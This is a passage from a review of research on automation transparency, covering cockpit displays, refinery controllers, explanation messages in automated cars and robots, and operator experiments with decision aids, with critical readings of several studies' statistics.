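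This diagram shows what the automation relies on, which is part of its reasoning. It would help a pilot whose autopilot is acting on a bad reading, but only if the system has detected the error, which doesn't always happen. On an Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast in 2008, two frozen sensors gave matching readings, so the system rejected the one that was working. A diagram that used the same comparison would presumably have marked the wrong data as valid.

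NASA set out to show that the displays worked in realistic conditions and that pilots found them usable and acceptable. The studies also measured workload and how efficiently crews completed checklists, but they were not designed to compare pilots who knew the automation's goal with pilots who didn't. Still, most pilots departed from a checklist when they did not understand a step, so people may also be reluctant to follow written instructions if they can't see the point of them.

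*Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes* (Sherry and Donnelly, 2019) addresses a simpler problem, that no single cockpit display showed which combination of automated functions was active. Lateral navigation, vertical navigation, the autopilot and the autothrottle can each be on or off, which gives 16 combinations. On American Airlines flight 903, the autothrottle disengaged by itself with the engines at idle while the aircraft was turning into a holding pattern. The aircraft slowed far below its minimum safe speed before a stall warning alerted the crew.

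The proposed display appears whenever the combination changes. If the automation made the change by itself, the affected part flashes for three seconds. The paper sets out a plan for testing the design. The crew of flight 903 needed a very basic action report showing that nothing was controlling the engines any longer.

The interpreter display, an add-on screen that Mumaw proposed in 2021, takes a similar approach. It shows in simple graphics what the automation is doing now and what it will do next, but leaves out the second of Wiener's three questions, "why is it doing that?" This omission deserves some weight because Mumaw drew on the earlier successful redesigns. However, he was trying to solve mode confusion, where pilots are wrong about what the automation is doing. A display can fix that and still leave pilots puzzled about the purpose of a manoeuvre they have identified correctly.

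In 2026 the trade press reported a more ambitious plan at Boeing. Aviation Today's *Boeing rewrites the cockpit playbook as regulators tighten the screws* (2026) gives the company's new watchword as "explainable automation", but attributes the idea to unnamed engineers and cites no company announcement. Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence* (2026) adds that Boeing wants every automated action to be "traceable, monitorable, and interruptible".

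Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a more limited change, to the angle-of-attack system of the new 737-10. The upgrade makes erroneous air data less likely and shortens the long checklist pilots must follow when the system fails. It should reduce the risk of a false trigger like the one that set off MCAS, but reducing that risk does not explain the automation's goal to pilots.

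"Explainable" could also mean several things. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *Boeing's new cockpit design*, a consultancy's commentary on the reports, lists what pilots would want to know from a display that combines several sensors: which data it used, how it reached its conclusion, how confident it was and what to do if it was wrong. Most of these items concern the machine's reasoning, and none of them is its goal.

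### A refinery controller that acts when nothing has happened

Aircraft automation usually acts in response to an event, such as a route restriction or an instruction from an air traffic controller. In refineries and chemical plants, a common type of automatic controller adjusts the process even when nothing has happened, because it continually searches for a cheaper way to run it.

Engineers call the method model predictive control. The controller has a mathematical model of the plant, and repeats three steps, often every minute or so:

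1. It uses the model to predict how temperatures, pressures and product quality will change.
2. It works out the adjustments that will bring the plant to the best operating point without breaking any limits.
3. It makes only the first of these adjustments, then takes new measurements and starts again.

In a simplified form, the controller looks for the settings *u* that

- minimise *c* × *u*, the cost of running the plant at those settings
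- keep *u* between its lower and upper limits
- keep the resulting measurements *y* between their limits.

The prices *c* and the limits define the machine's goal. Engineers typically choose the prices and the outermost limits. Operators can often tighten the limits but not change the prices, so they supervise a machine whose goal engineers have largely set.

In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) designed a display to support the operators of these controllers. They began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people need to know and decide in their work, and found that the existing displays relied on tables of numbers. Their design case study helps show what such a display should contain, but without a controlled comparison it can't show how much operators gain from knowing the controller's goals.

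An invented example shows why a table of numbers may not be enough. Suppose a distillation column uses steam to remove an impurity from a product, and the impurity in per cent is 5 − 0.4 × *s*, where *s* is the steam in tonnes an hour. The column is using 9 tonnes an hour, so the impurity is 1.4%. The customer accepts up to 2% and pays no more for a purer product. Steam costs $20 a tonne.

The controller gradually cuts the steam to 7.5 tonnes an hour, when the impurity reaches 2%. This saves $30 an hour. The operator sees the steam falling and the product getting worse, with no alarm and no change in the raw material. A table would show all the readings correctly but wouldn't explain them. An action report ("reducing steam") would repeat what the operator can already see, and there is no trigger to report. A projection ("impurity will settle at 2.0%") would show that the change will stop,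 but it might still look like a fault. Only the goal, "cutting steam cost, impurity limit 2%", would explain why the controller is cutting the steam.

An operator who doesn't know the goal may well set the minimum steam back to 9 tonnes. The controller will apply that minimum, and the plant will lose the whole saving.

Now suppose the operator is right to worry, because the instrument that measures the impurity reads 0.3 percentage points too low. When it shows 2%, the true figure is 2.3%, and the customer will reject the product. Forcing the steam back to 9 tonnes would solve the problem, but so would lowering the controller's impurity limit to 1.7%. The controller would then settle at 8.25 tonnes of steam, which preserves half of the saving.

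To choose the second remedy, the operator has to know that the controller's goal is to save steam and that the impurity limit keeps it from saving more. Showing who set each number on the display would also help, since the operator may be allowed to tighten the limit but would have to ask an engineer about the price.

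## Experiments comparing what and why messages, in cars and robots

Unlike pilots and refinery operators, most drivers receive no professional training on the systems they supervise, so a car's designers have to fit what the driver needs to know into a short message. An often-cited Stanford University experiment tested whether messages about what the car is doing, such as "Car is braking," work better than messages about why, such as "Obstacle ahead."

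### "Car is braking" against "Obstacle ahead"

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested 64 students aged 18 to 27 in a driving simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. Each student drove a 12-kilometre course for about half an hour. Whenever debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared, the car braked by itself. Three groups heard a voice alert about a second before the car braked, and a fourth heard no alert.

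| | With "why" message | Without "why" message |
|---|---|---|
| **With action report** | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | "Car is braking" |
| **Without action report** | "Obstacle ahead" | No message |

The messages affected three things:

- **Steering:** Students who heard only "Car is braking" strayed over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the combined message. Without the action report, adding "Obstacle ahead" made no difference.
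- **Acceptance:** Students who heard about the obstacle gave the car higher marks for being intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable (24.3 against 21.4).
- **Feelings:** Students felt worst with the combined message and best with "Obstacle ahead" alone.

Koo and colleagues recommend the combined message where safety is critical, even though drivers dislike it. They suggest that "Obstacle ahead" alone may be best at other times.

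The steering result is less certain than it looks. Koo and colleagues compared the groups on six measures of driving and found no significant difference on the other five (collisions, speeding, red lights, missed stop signs and driving time). If the messages had no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result among six independent measures would still be about 26%. The reported statistic, F(1,60) = 6.92, gives p = 0.011, slightly above the 0.01 that the paper states. A standard correction for six measures would require p below 0.0083, which the result narrowly misses. But the gap between 2.81 and 1.06 is large, at about 1.3 standard deviations, so the experiment is worth repeating with more drivers.

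The figures for feelings have a more basic problem. The paper describes the index as an average of ten-point ratings for "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated", reversed so that a higher score means a better mood. But it gives 15.57 for the group that supposedly felt worst and 11.75 for the group that supposedly felt best. The first group should have the lower score, and both numbers are too high for an average on a ten-point scale. They are most likely sums of the three ratings without the reversal, which would fit the conclusion that drivers disliked the combined message. If the ratings were reversed as described, the conclusion is backwards. The reported significance level of p < 0.001 is also wrong, because F(1,60) = 5.90 gives p = 0.018.

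Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" makes drivers passive because, once they hear that the car is in charge of the brakes, they stop feeling responsible for the steering too. The experiment did not measure how responsible drivers felt, so this is a hypothesis. It must also account for why the students who heard the combined message steered best, although they too heard that the car was braking. Koo and colleagues' second explanation is that drivers who hear only what the car is doing are left wondering why.

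These results don't show what happens when a driver doesn't know the car's goal. "Obstacle ahead" names what triggered the braking, not the goal, and all four groups already knew the goal because the experimenters had told every student beforehand that the car would brake by itself only for safety. "Obstacle ahead" would also be useful in a car with no automation, because it warns the driver about the road. The experiment therefore compares a report on the car with a warning about a hazard at least as much as it compares "what" with "why". The paper's subtitle mentions driver understanding, but the experimenters did not test it.

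### Before or after the car acts

Koo's messages all came before the braking. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) varied the timing of the messages for 32 people in a simulated car that did all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events.

| Drive | Timing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | None |
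| Before | 7 seconds before the car acted | "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." |
| After | Within 1 second after the car acted | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Permission | Explanation, then a request for approval 7 seconds later | "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?" |

People trusted the car significantly more when it explained its actions before taking them than in any of the other three drives. They also liked this car better than the silent one and the one that asked permission. When Du and colleagues averaged the "before" and "after" drives, explaining did not significantly raise trust above the silent drive (p = 0.48). Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly among the four drives.

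People rated the car that asked permission as less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they placed it about level with the "before" drive.

All the messages paired a trigger with an action, so the experiment did not vary the goal. But changing the timing also changed the kind of information. "Slowing down" is a projection when it comes seven seconds early, while "changed lanes" describes a movement the passenger has already felt. The extra trust may have come from knowing what the car would do next. The explanations were also correct, so the results don't cover explanations with errors, which *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) investigates.

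Each drive also had different events, so some of the difference in trust could be due to the events. For example, the oversized vehicle appeared only in the "before" drive, and the abruptly stopped truck only in the "after" drive. Nobody heard an explanation for the change of route for efficiency, because it happened in the silent drive. A statement of the goal would probably have been most informative for that event, since nothing on the road would reveal the goal.

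Du and colleagues attribute the differences between earlier studies' results to when the car gave its explanation. In 2016, Koo and others found that alerts before the car acted reduced anxiety and increased drivers' sense of control. In 2017, Forster and others reported more trust when a voice described what the car was about to do. In 2018, Körber and others explained requests to take over only after the event and found no significant gain in trust, although people felt they understood the system better. These results fit the timing explanation, but with so few studies, other differences between them could also account for the pattern. For instance, Koo's participants were driving, while Du's had nothing to do.

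### Adding notice, detail and sympathy

An early message gives the driver time as well as information. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, varied the two separately. Their 23 participants played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards a construction zone, where they had to take over. In every version, a beep signalled the takeover 15 seconds before the car reached the zone. Some versions added a general notice 15 seconds before the beep, some added an explanation after the beep, and some gave the explanation 15 seconds before the beep.

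Participants preferred advance notice and spoken explanations to the beep alone. The explanations described a hazard, such as a red car that had changed lanes three times in ten seconds and might have an ill or drunk driver. Like "Obstacle ahead", they gave the trigger and would have helped a driver in any car.

People don't want explanations all the time. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes an on-road study by Kim and others in which an experimenter played the part of the automation. Passengers preferred explanations in risky traffic to constant information about the car's behaviour. In an online survey, *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), respondents also wanted explanations mainly in emergencies and near-crashes.

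In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), 39 people rode in an immersive simulator and heard either vague or specific spoken explanations. Both kinds made them feel safer and less anxious, and neither was significantly better. But more people thought about taking over the car at certain points when the explanations were specific. A car maker might see this as a failure, but it could be an advantage for an operator who can override the machine, if the urge to take over comes when it is making a mistake.

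Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, come close to isolating the effect of adding a reason. They showed 270 people online videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each person saw one situation with three kinds of message: the car's status or decision alone, the same with a neutral reason, and the reason with soothing words added. The paper calls the first kind "no explanation", but it was a report of the car's action.

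Adding the neutral reason lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points on a five-point scale and improved people's feelings by 0.19. Trust also differed significantly among the kinds of message. The soothing version improved feelings further, although it had no more information about the car. But people were no more satisfied with the explanations that gave reasons, and no more willing to use the car. The definition of a reason doesn't distinguish triggers from goals, so the gains could come from either.

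The analysis also treated the 810 sets of answers as if they came from 810 people. Each person saw only one driving situation, so this makes the comparison between situations look more certain than it is. In that comparison, Jin and colleagues found greater satisfaction with explanations in emergencies than in ordinary following, which agrees with the road study and the survey.

In *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities*, Schneider (2025) tested lights, sounds, text, vibration and augmented reality. The feedback improved passengers' experience in three experiments, but a fourth showed its limits when the car had a non-dangerous failure. Most of the successes in this research come from cars that behaved sensibly. An explanation can reassure a passenger about an odd but correct manoeuvre without making a failure any more acceptable.

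### Explaining a car by its aims

The researchers in these experiments wrote the messages themselves. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, let other people write them. Fifty-four Americans watched short animations of traffic from above, with one car in blue, and learned where that car was going. They then answered four requests in their own words:

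- **Description:** Describe what the car did.
- **Aims:** Explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal.
- **Mechanism:** Explain how the situation influenced it.
- **Alternatives:** Describe changes to the situation that would make it act differently.

A second group of 382 people rated 986 of the answers, excluding the plain descriptions. They rated answers about aims and mechanism almost equally, and both slightly above answers about alternatives (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). The differences in trust were even smaller, and the one for aims was not statistically significant.

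The quality of an answer mattered much more than which request it answered. In one animation, the blue car turns right and stops for pedestrians. Among the responses to the request about aims, one saying the car did so "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians" averaged 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06.

A second analysis gives clearer support for mentioning goals. For all three requests, the best predictor of an answer's quality and trust ratings was how far the rater thought it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. The raters had not been told where the car was going, so an answer that mentioned a goal could tell them something new. But the same person judged both the content and the quality of each answer, so raters who liked an answer may have been more likely to see a goal in it.

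The low ratings for alternatives need similar caution, because the request covered only alternatives that change the trigger, such as "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped." An alternative that changes the car's action, such as "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians," points to the car's goal by showing what it was trying to avoid. Earlier research found that people preferred explanations by alternatives when a simple program judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a self-driving car more like a person with intentions, which would make its aims more important to them.

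Their data give this some support. People wrote about the car's goals just as much when the instructions called it a "self-driving car" as when they called it a "car". Even when asked only to describe what the car did, they used phrases such as "waited to" or "in order to" in 38% of answers. Many of these cases were "waited to", which is weak evidence that people believed the car had goals. Still, people seem to readily infer a goal when they can see the whole scene and the car behaves like an ordinary driver. In that case, a display that states the same goal would add little.

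Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations that cite a car's aims help people predict what it will do. This matters more to a supervisor than whether the explanations are satisfying.

### Goals and beliefs of robots

Some robots' software contains explicit goals, so researchers can directly vary the goal in an explanation. These systems, called belief-desire-intention agents, store beliefs about the world, desires (goals), and intentions (the plans they have adopted). *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) gives the example of a boy who opens a window. His action can be explained by a belief (he believed someone was outside) or by a goal (he wanted to see who was there). The belief usually corresponds to the trigger as the machine perceived it.

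*Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer, 2010) develops explanations of this kind for virtual characters in training exercises, because trainees learn more when they understand why the characters act as they do. According to later researchers, the paper's experiment showed that understanding depends on how abstract the stated goal is. Rasmussen's hierarchy raises the same problem of how abstractly to state a goal in any display of goals.

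*Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) compared goal-based and belief-based explanations of a robot's actions, given to children and adults. Kaptein's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, which includes this work, concludes that people prefer different types of explanation and that robots should adapt to those preferences. Adapting would be awkward in a cockpit or control room, where several people may share one display.

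The results least favourable to goals come from a survey in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025). Thirty-three volunteers from universities read about a kitchen robot's unexpected actions. In one example, a person asks the robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens the door. For each action, the volunteers rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5.

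| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The action | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| A long list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of the robot's intentions | 3.34 |

Stating the high-level goal was rated hardly better than repeating the action, but in a case like this the person has just set that goal. The robot went to the dishwasher first because the door was closed, and "I am loading the cups" doesn't explain that. The useful goal is the one immediately behind the movement, which is to open the door before picking anything up. Wang and colleagues conclude that a good explanation should include both the intention behind the confusing action and the relevant facts. The ratings are therefore evidence against stating a goal the operator already knows,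 but they don't show whether it helps to state a goal that somebody else has set. Participants also rated all six explanations side by side, which may have made the two shortest look worse than they would have on their own.

The volunteers wanted explanations mainly when the robot surprised them. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. The published range of 1.9 to 5.6 understates the uncertainty, because the 120 responses came from only 33 people.

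### Leaving out a goal that explains nothing

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) provides a method for deciding when an explanation should include the goal. People who ask why a machine did something often mean "why this instead of that?", and the method removes anything irrelevant to that comparison.

Suppose a robot takes its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A full explanation of why it took the card contains six items:

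- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, a colleague who has a coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop.

If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation keeps only two items, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. The explanation omits the goal of getting kitchen coffee because either card would have served that goal.

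Winikoff tested the explanations online with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, one read shorter ones and one read none. People trusted both systems significantly more with the shorter explanations than with the full ones. For the robot, the median trust score out of 5 was 3.5 with the shorter explanations and 3.0 with the full ones. For the drone, the scores were 3.67 and 3.17. Neither the shorter nor the full explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none.

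The analysis used 104 of the 161 responses. Winikoff dropped 30 people who failed attention checks and another 27 whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed. The second exclusion is a weakness, because trust was one of the outcomes studied.

Explanations can also reduce compliance. Kaptein's thesis reports that children sometimes follow a robot's suggestions more often when it gives no reasons. Winikoff cites a similar result from Kaptein and colleagues, who speculated that people may be put off by hearing what they already know. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. Either problem could arise with a display that repeats an obvious goal.

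The shorter explanations leave out much more than shared goals, so the experiment doesn't show that omitting the goal increased trust. But the method behind them implies a useful rule that an explanation should state the goal when the action the operator expected would not have served it. If a driver wonders why the car braked instead of steering around a crate, the explanation can leave out the goal, because both actions avoid a collision. If the operator of the tunnel robot wonders why it turned back instead of carrying on, the explanation needs to mention saving the battery, which carrying on would not do.

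To apply this rule, a designer has to know which alternative the operator had in mind. In one pancake scenario, the short explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full version. Winikoff thinks they had probably never expected the robot to toss the pancake, and recommends letting users name the alternative. That requires time to ask, which a passenger may have but a driver whose car has just braked does not.

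## Experiments with operators who supervise machines or judge their advice

Most experiments with cars and household robots asked people what they thought of an explanation. Researchers who study the supervision of drones and other uncrewed vehicles have more often measured how people act on one, particularly whether they follow a machine's good advice and reject its bad advice. Their results are fairly consistent but reveal little about hidden goals, because participants nearly always knew what the machine was trying to achieve.

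### Choosing which vehicle to send

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), which became a model for later experiments, participants directed several kinds of uninhabited vehicle and decided in each mission whether to accept a software agent's recommended plan. One display showed the agent's intent and plan, another added its reasoning, and the fullest added predicted outcomes and their uncertainty, such as doubt about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Participants performed better with more information, without the higher workload and slower responses that earlier research had found. Every display included the agent's intent, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding reasoning and predictions.

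*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies of displays based on the same SAT levels. Greater transparency raised people's trust in the agents, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further.

Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have since run a long series of experiments on a similar task. The participant sees two vehicles on a map and has to send one on a mission. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and leaves the other as Plan B. The vehicles are scored on how long they take to arrive, how easily others can detect them and how much fuel they use, and lower scores are better. Each mission gives these three capabilities different weights. Hazards such as thunderstorms change a vehicle's scores only if they lie on its route.

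An invented mission shows how the aid can go wrong:

| Capability | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 40% | 20 minutes, plus 14 for a storm on its route | 30 minutes |
| Discoverability | 40% | 30 | 25 |
| Fuel consumption | 20% | 50 | 60 |

The better vehicle is the one that wins on capabilities worth more than half of the total weight. Without the storm, vehicle 1 would win on time and fuel, which are worth 60%. The storm raises vehicle 1's time to 34 minutes, so vehicle 2 wins on time and discoverability, which are worth 80%. If the aid does not account for the storm, it will recommend the wrong vehicle.

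The most basic display shows only how much weight the aid gives each capability. An intermediate version adds the aid's final scores, such as 20 minutes for vehicle 1, but the participant would have to redo the sum to find the mistake. The fullest version also shows which hazards the aid included and how much it added or subtracted for each, so a participant could see at a glance that the aid left out the storm on the map.

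The fullest display therefore adds the aid's reasoning and its projection of how each hazard will affect the vehicle. It does not add the aid's goal. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) states that participants knew the aid's goals and intent whichever display they had, and the weights were always on the screen. The participant and the aid also had the same goal, which was to find the best vehicle for the mission.

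If the aid had instead been instructed to keep the faster vehicle in reserve for the next day, the display could have shown every score correctly and the participant would still have seen no reason for the recommendation. None of these experiments included such a situation.

### Good advice accepted, bad advice still missed

In their 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues compared the intermediate display with the fullest one. They gave 193 people 120 missions each, with an aid that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a similar experiment with 131 students and an aid that was right 75% of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues ran two more with an aid that was right 80% of the time. The last three experiments compared the fullest display with the most basic one. The table shows what the fullest display changed.

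| Experiment | Accepting good advice | Rejecting bad advice | Time for correct decisions | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 193 people | 94%, up from 88% | No significant change | 13.5 seconds, down from 18.0 | 53.0 out of 100, down from 57.6 |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 people | Better | No significant change | Faster | Lower |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment, 73 people | 92%, up from 88% | No significant change | No significant change | Not compared |
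| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment, 88 people | Better | No significant change | Faster | No significant change |

In all four experiments, people accepted more good advice but got no better at rejecting bad advice. One possible reason is that a detailed display makes people more willing to agree with whatever the aid recommends. Participants did shift towards agreement in the 2024 experiment and in the first of the two by Tatasciore and colleagues. They did not accept clearly more bad advice, so they were not blindly following the aid. But the benefit was smallest on the missions where the machine was wrong, which is when an operator is most needed.

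People could see the aid's errors if they checked the screen. When the aid was right 90% of the time, people with the fullest display rejected only 65% of its bad recommendations, about the same as the 67% for people with the intermediate display. When the aid was less reliable, people with the fullest display rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues think people checked less carefully when the aid had usually been right. That seems likely, but the figure for the reliable aid is based on few cases, because it made errors on only 12 missions per person and some of those errors didn't affect the recommendation.

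The fullest display did help people who worked with the less reliable aid. With the intermediate display, they accepted good advice less often than people with the reliable aid did. With the fullest display, this difference largely disappeared, presumably because they could judge each recommendation on its merits instead of relying on the aid's reputation.

This experiment defined success more strictly than the others in the table, which counted only the participant's choice. To score a point for accepting good advice, participants had to choose the right vehicle and correctly say whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who chose the right vehicle but missed a harmless error in the calculation scored nothing. The fullest display made such errors much easier to spot, so some of the rise from 88% to 94% may reflect better checking of the calculation rather than better choices of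 vehicle.

### Reasons without a recommendation

An explanation may make people lazy because it comes with an answer. If so, they might think harder when shown the same information without a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students, who completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group had no extra information, one had the intermediate display and one had the fullest display.

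Students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without one. The system's recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, so students did slightly better than the system even without its help. That makes the task quite unlike supervising an autopilot or a refinery controller, whose calculations an operator could not repeat in 15 seconds.

Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the extra information improved choices only when a recommendation came with it. Their statistics don't quite support "only", because although the improvement was significant with recommendations and not without them, the difference between the two improvements was not significant (p = 0.28). The experiment counts against the idea that people benefit more from reasons when they get no recommendation. Without recommendations, participants were slightly better at noticing inaccurate information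 (94% against 93%), but this didn't lead to better choices.

The decision times help explain the large time saving in the 2023 experiment:

| Extra information | Average time for a correct decision |
|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds |
| Final scores | 19.9 seconds |
| Final scores and how the system calculated them | 15.7 seconds |

Showing only final scores slowed people by almost six seconds, and adding the calculation removed most of that delay. The 2023 experiment had no group without extra information, so its 4.5-second saving may also have come mainly from removing a delay caused by the intermediate display. A partly explained recommendation can evidently take longer to check than one with a full explanation or none. Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple symbols on the fullest display, and suggest that the written explanations in some earlier studies gave people more to process.

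### Time, money and attention

Operators often have to decide quickly. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission. The shorter limit was demanding, because participants in the 2023 experiment had averaged 13.5 seconds for a correct decision even with the fullest display. Under the 12-second limit, people used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from time pressure.

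Higher stakes seem to make people more careful. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) varied how much money participants could lose by choosing wrongly. Participants could pay to check the aid's advice with a calculator. When the stakes were high, they checked more often and rejected more of the bad advice. Greater transparency did not make their decisions more accurate, but it led them to check less often and eliminated the extra time they otherwise spent on high-stakes decisions.

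Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, since repeating a calculation the display already shows is a waste. But people might check less because a detailed display looks trustworthy. Accuracy did not change overall, which favours Loft and colleagues' interpretation for an aid like this one. The same result would be less reassuring with a machine whose displayed reasoning might not match what it actually did.

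Designers could also let operators ask for an explanation when they want one. Tatasciore and colleagues tried this by letting participants choose between the basic and the fullest display for each mission. The fullest display appeared immediately and added little clutter, yet people chose it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Twelve of the 73 participants in the first experiment never chose it, nor did 21 of the 88 in the second. People chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not for missions with more money at stake. They were no more accurate with the choice than with either display all the time.

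Practice seems to matter as well. In the second experiment, participants completed three blocks of 50 missions. Those with the fullest display were no better than those with the basic one at telling good advice from bad in the first block, but they were clearly better in the last (by 0.6 standard deviations). These comparisons involve fewer than 60 people each, but they suggest that learning to use such a display can take a couple of hours. A short experiment could easily miss the benefit, and an operator who rarely sees the display might never gain it.

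Some people may not benefit from transparency. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports an experiment with no, medium or high transparency on the same kind of task. Attention control is the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions. Extra information about the aid's reasoning made people with higher attention control more accurate, but made no difference to people with lower attention control. Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment had the same three conditions and also measured attention control, but they did not report those results. The two papers may therefore describe the same students, in which case they are not independent evidence.

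In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the system told participants whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully. These reminders did not make them more accurate, with or without the extra reasoning, although the extra reasoning helped by itself.

An aid can also indicate when its advice is less certain. In the 2024 experiment, half of the participants saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good, and took longer. These effects cancelled out, so people who saw the labels did no better overall than people who didn't. A confidence label is a kind of projection, because it indicates how likely the advice is to turn out right. It gives operators a reason to look for an error but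 doesn't help them find it.

### Ships on converging paths

Sailors and air traffic controllers say two craft are in "conflict" when their paths will bring them too close together. Everyone involved wants to avoid a collision, so this is not a goal conflict, but an operator can still disagree with a machine's way of avoiding one.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied this kind of disagreement with a simple ship simulation. Participants learned that international rules generally require the ship that gives way to pass behind the other, which in this task meant turning right. An aid called Caskade then advised them to turn left or right. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, participants had followed Caskade 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. They followed it much more often when it advised turning right (89%) than left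 (63%). They were evidently more willing to accept advice that matched the rule they had learned. This caution hurt their performance, because ships passed more than twice as far apart when participants followed the advice.

In the earlier study, Caskade considered only how far apart the ships would pass and how small a detour it could recommend. For the new experiment, Pharmer and colleagues added the collision rules as a third factor and told participants about it in advance. Caskade gave each possible turn a penalty between 0 and 1 on each factor, and recommended the turn with the lower total. Invented figures show how this could change its advice:

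| Penalty | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Passing distance | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Detour | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Collision rules | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total without the rules | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Total with the rules | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The old Caskade would have recommended turning left here, and the new one would recommend turning right.

Seventy-two psychology students took part online, facing 32 situations that required a turn. Caskade gave the wrong advice in four. Participants followed its advice more often than those in the earlier study had, and steered more safely as a result. Pharmer and colleagues attribute this to the explanation. But they had changed the advice as well as the instructions, and participants already preferred to turn right. People will agree more often with a machine that recommends what they were going to do anyway, whether or not its advice is explained. To separate the effect of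 the explanation from that of the new advice, the researchers would have to give everyone the new Caskade and explain it to only half of them.

The message they added is harder to classify than most. Caskade used the three factors to choose between turns, so they count as reasoning. They also describe its goals: a wide berth, a short detour and a lawful manoeuvre. An operator who knew only that Caskade was meant to avoid collisions could not have predicted when it would leave a narrower gap to obey the rules. When a machine balances several aims, describing its reasoning may also reveal its goals.

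In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of the participants Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. As in the experiment with uninhabited vehicles, this did not help. Participants also followed the advice less often on harder problems. The researchers had expected them to rely on the aid more there, but it also made more mistakes on those problems and so lost their trust.

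In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked participants to infer a ship's goal from its movements. Six ships moved around the participant's own ship, and one of them was either hunting it or shadowing it at a constant distance. Participants had to work out which ship was hostile, and what it was doing, by moving and watching how the others responded. About a quarter of each ship's movements were random. In earlier studies without an aid, people had identified both the ship and its behaviour about half of the time, compared with the 8% expected from guessing.

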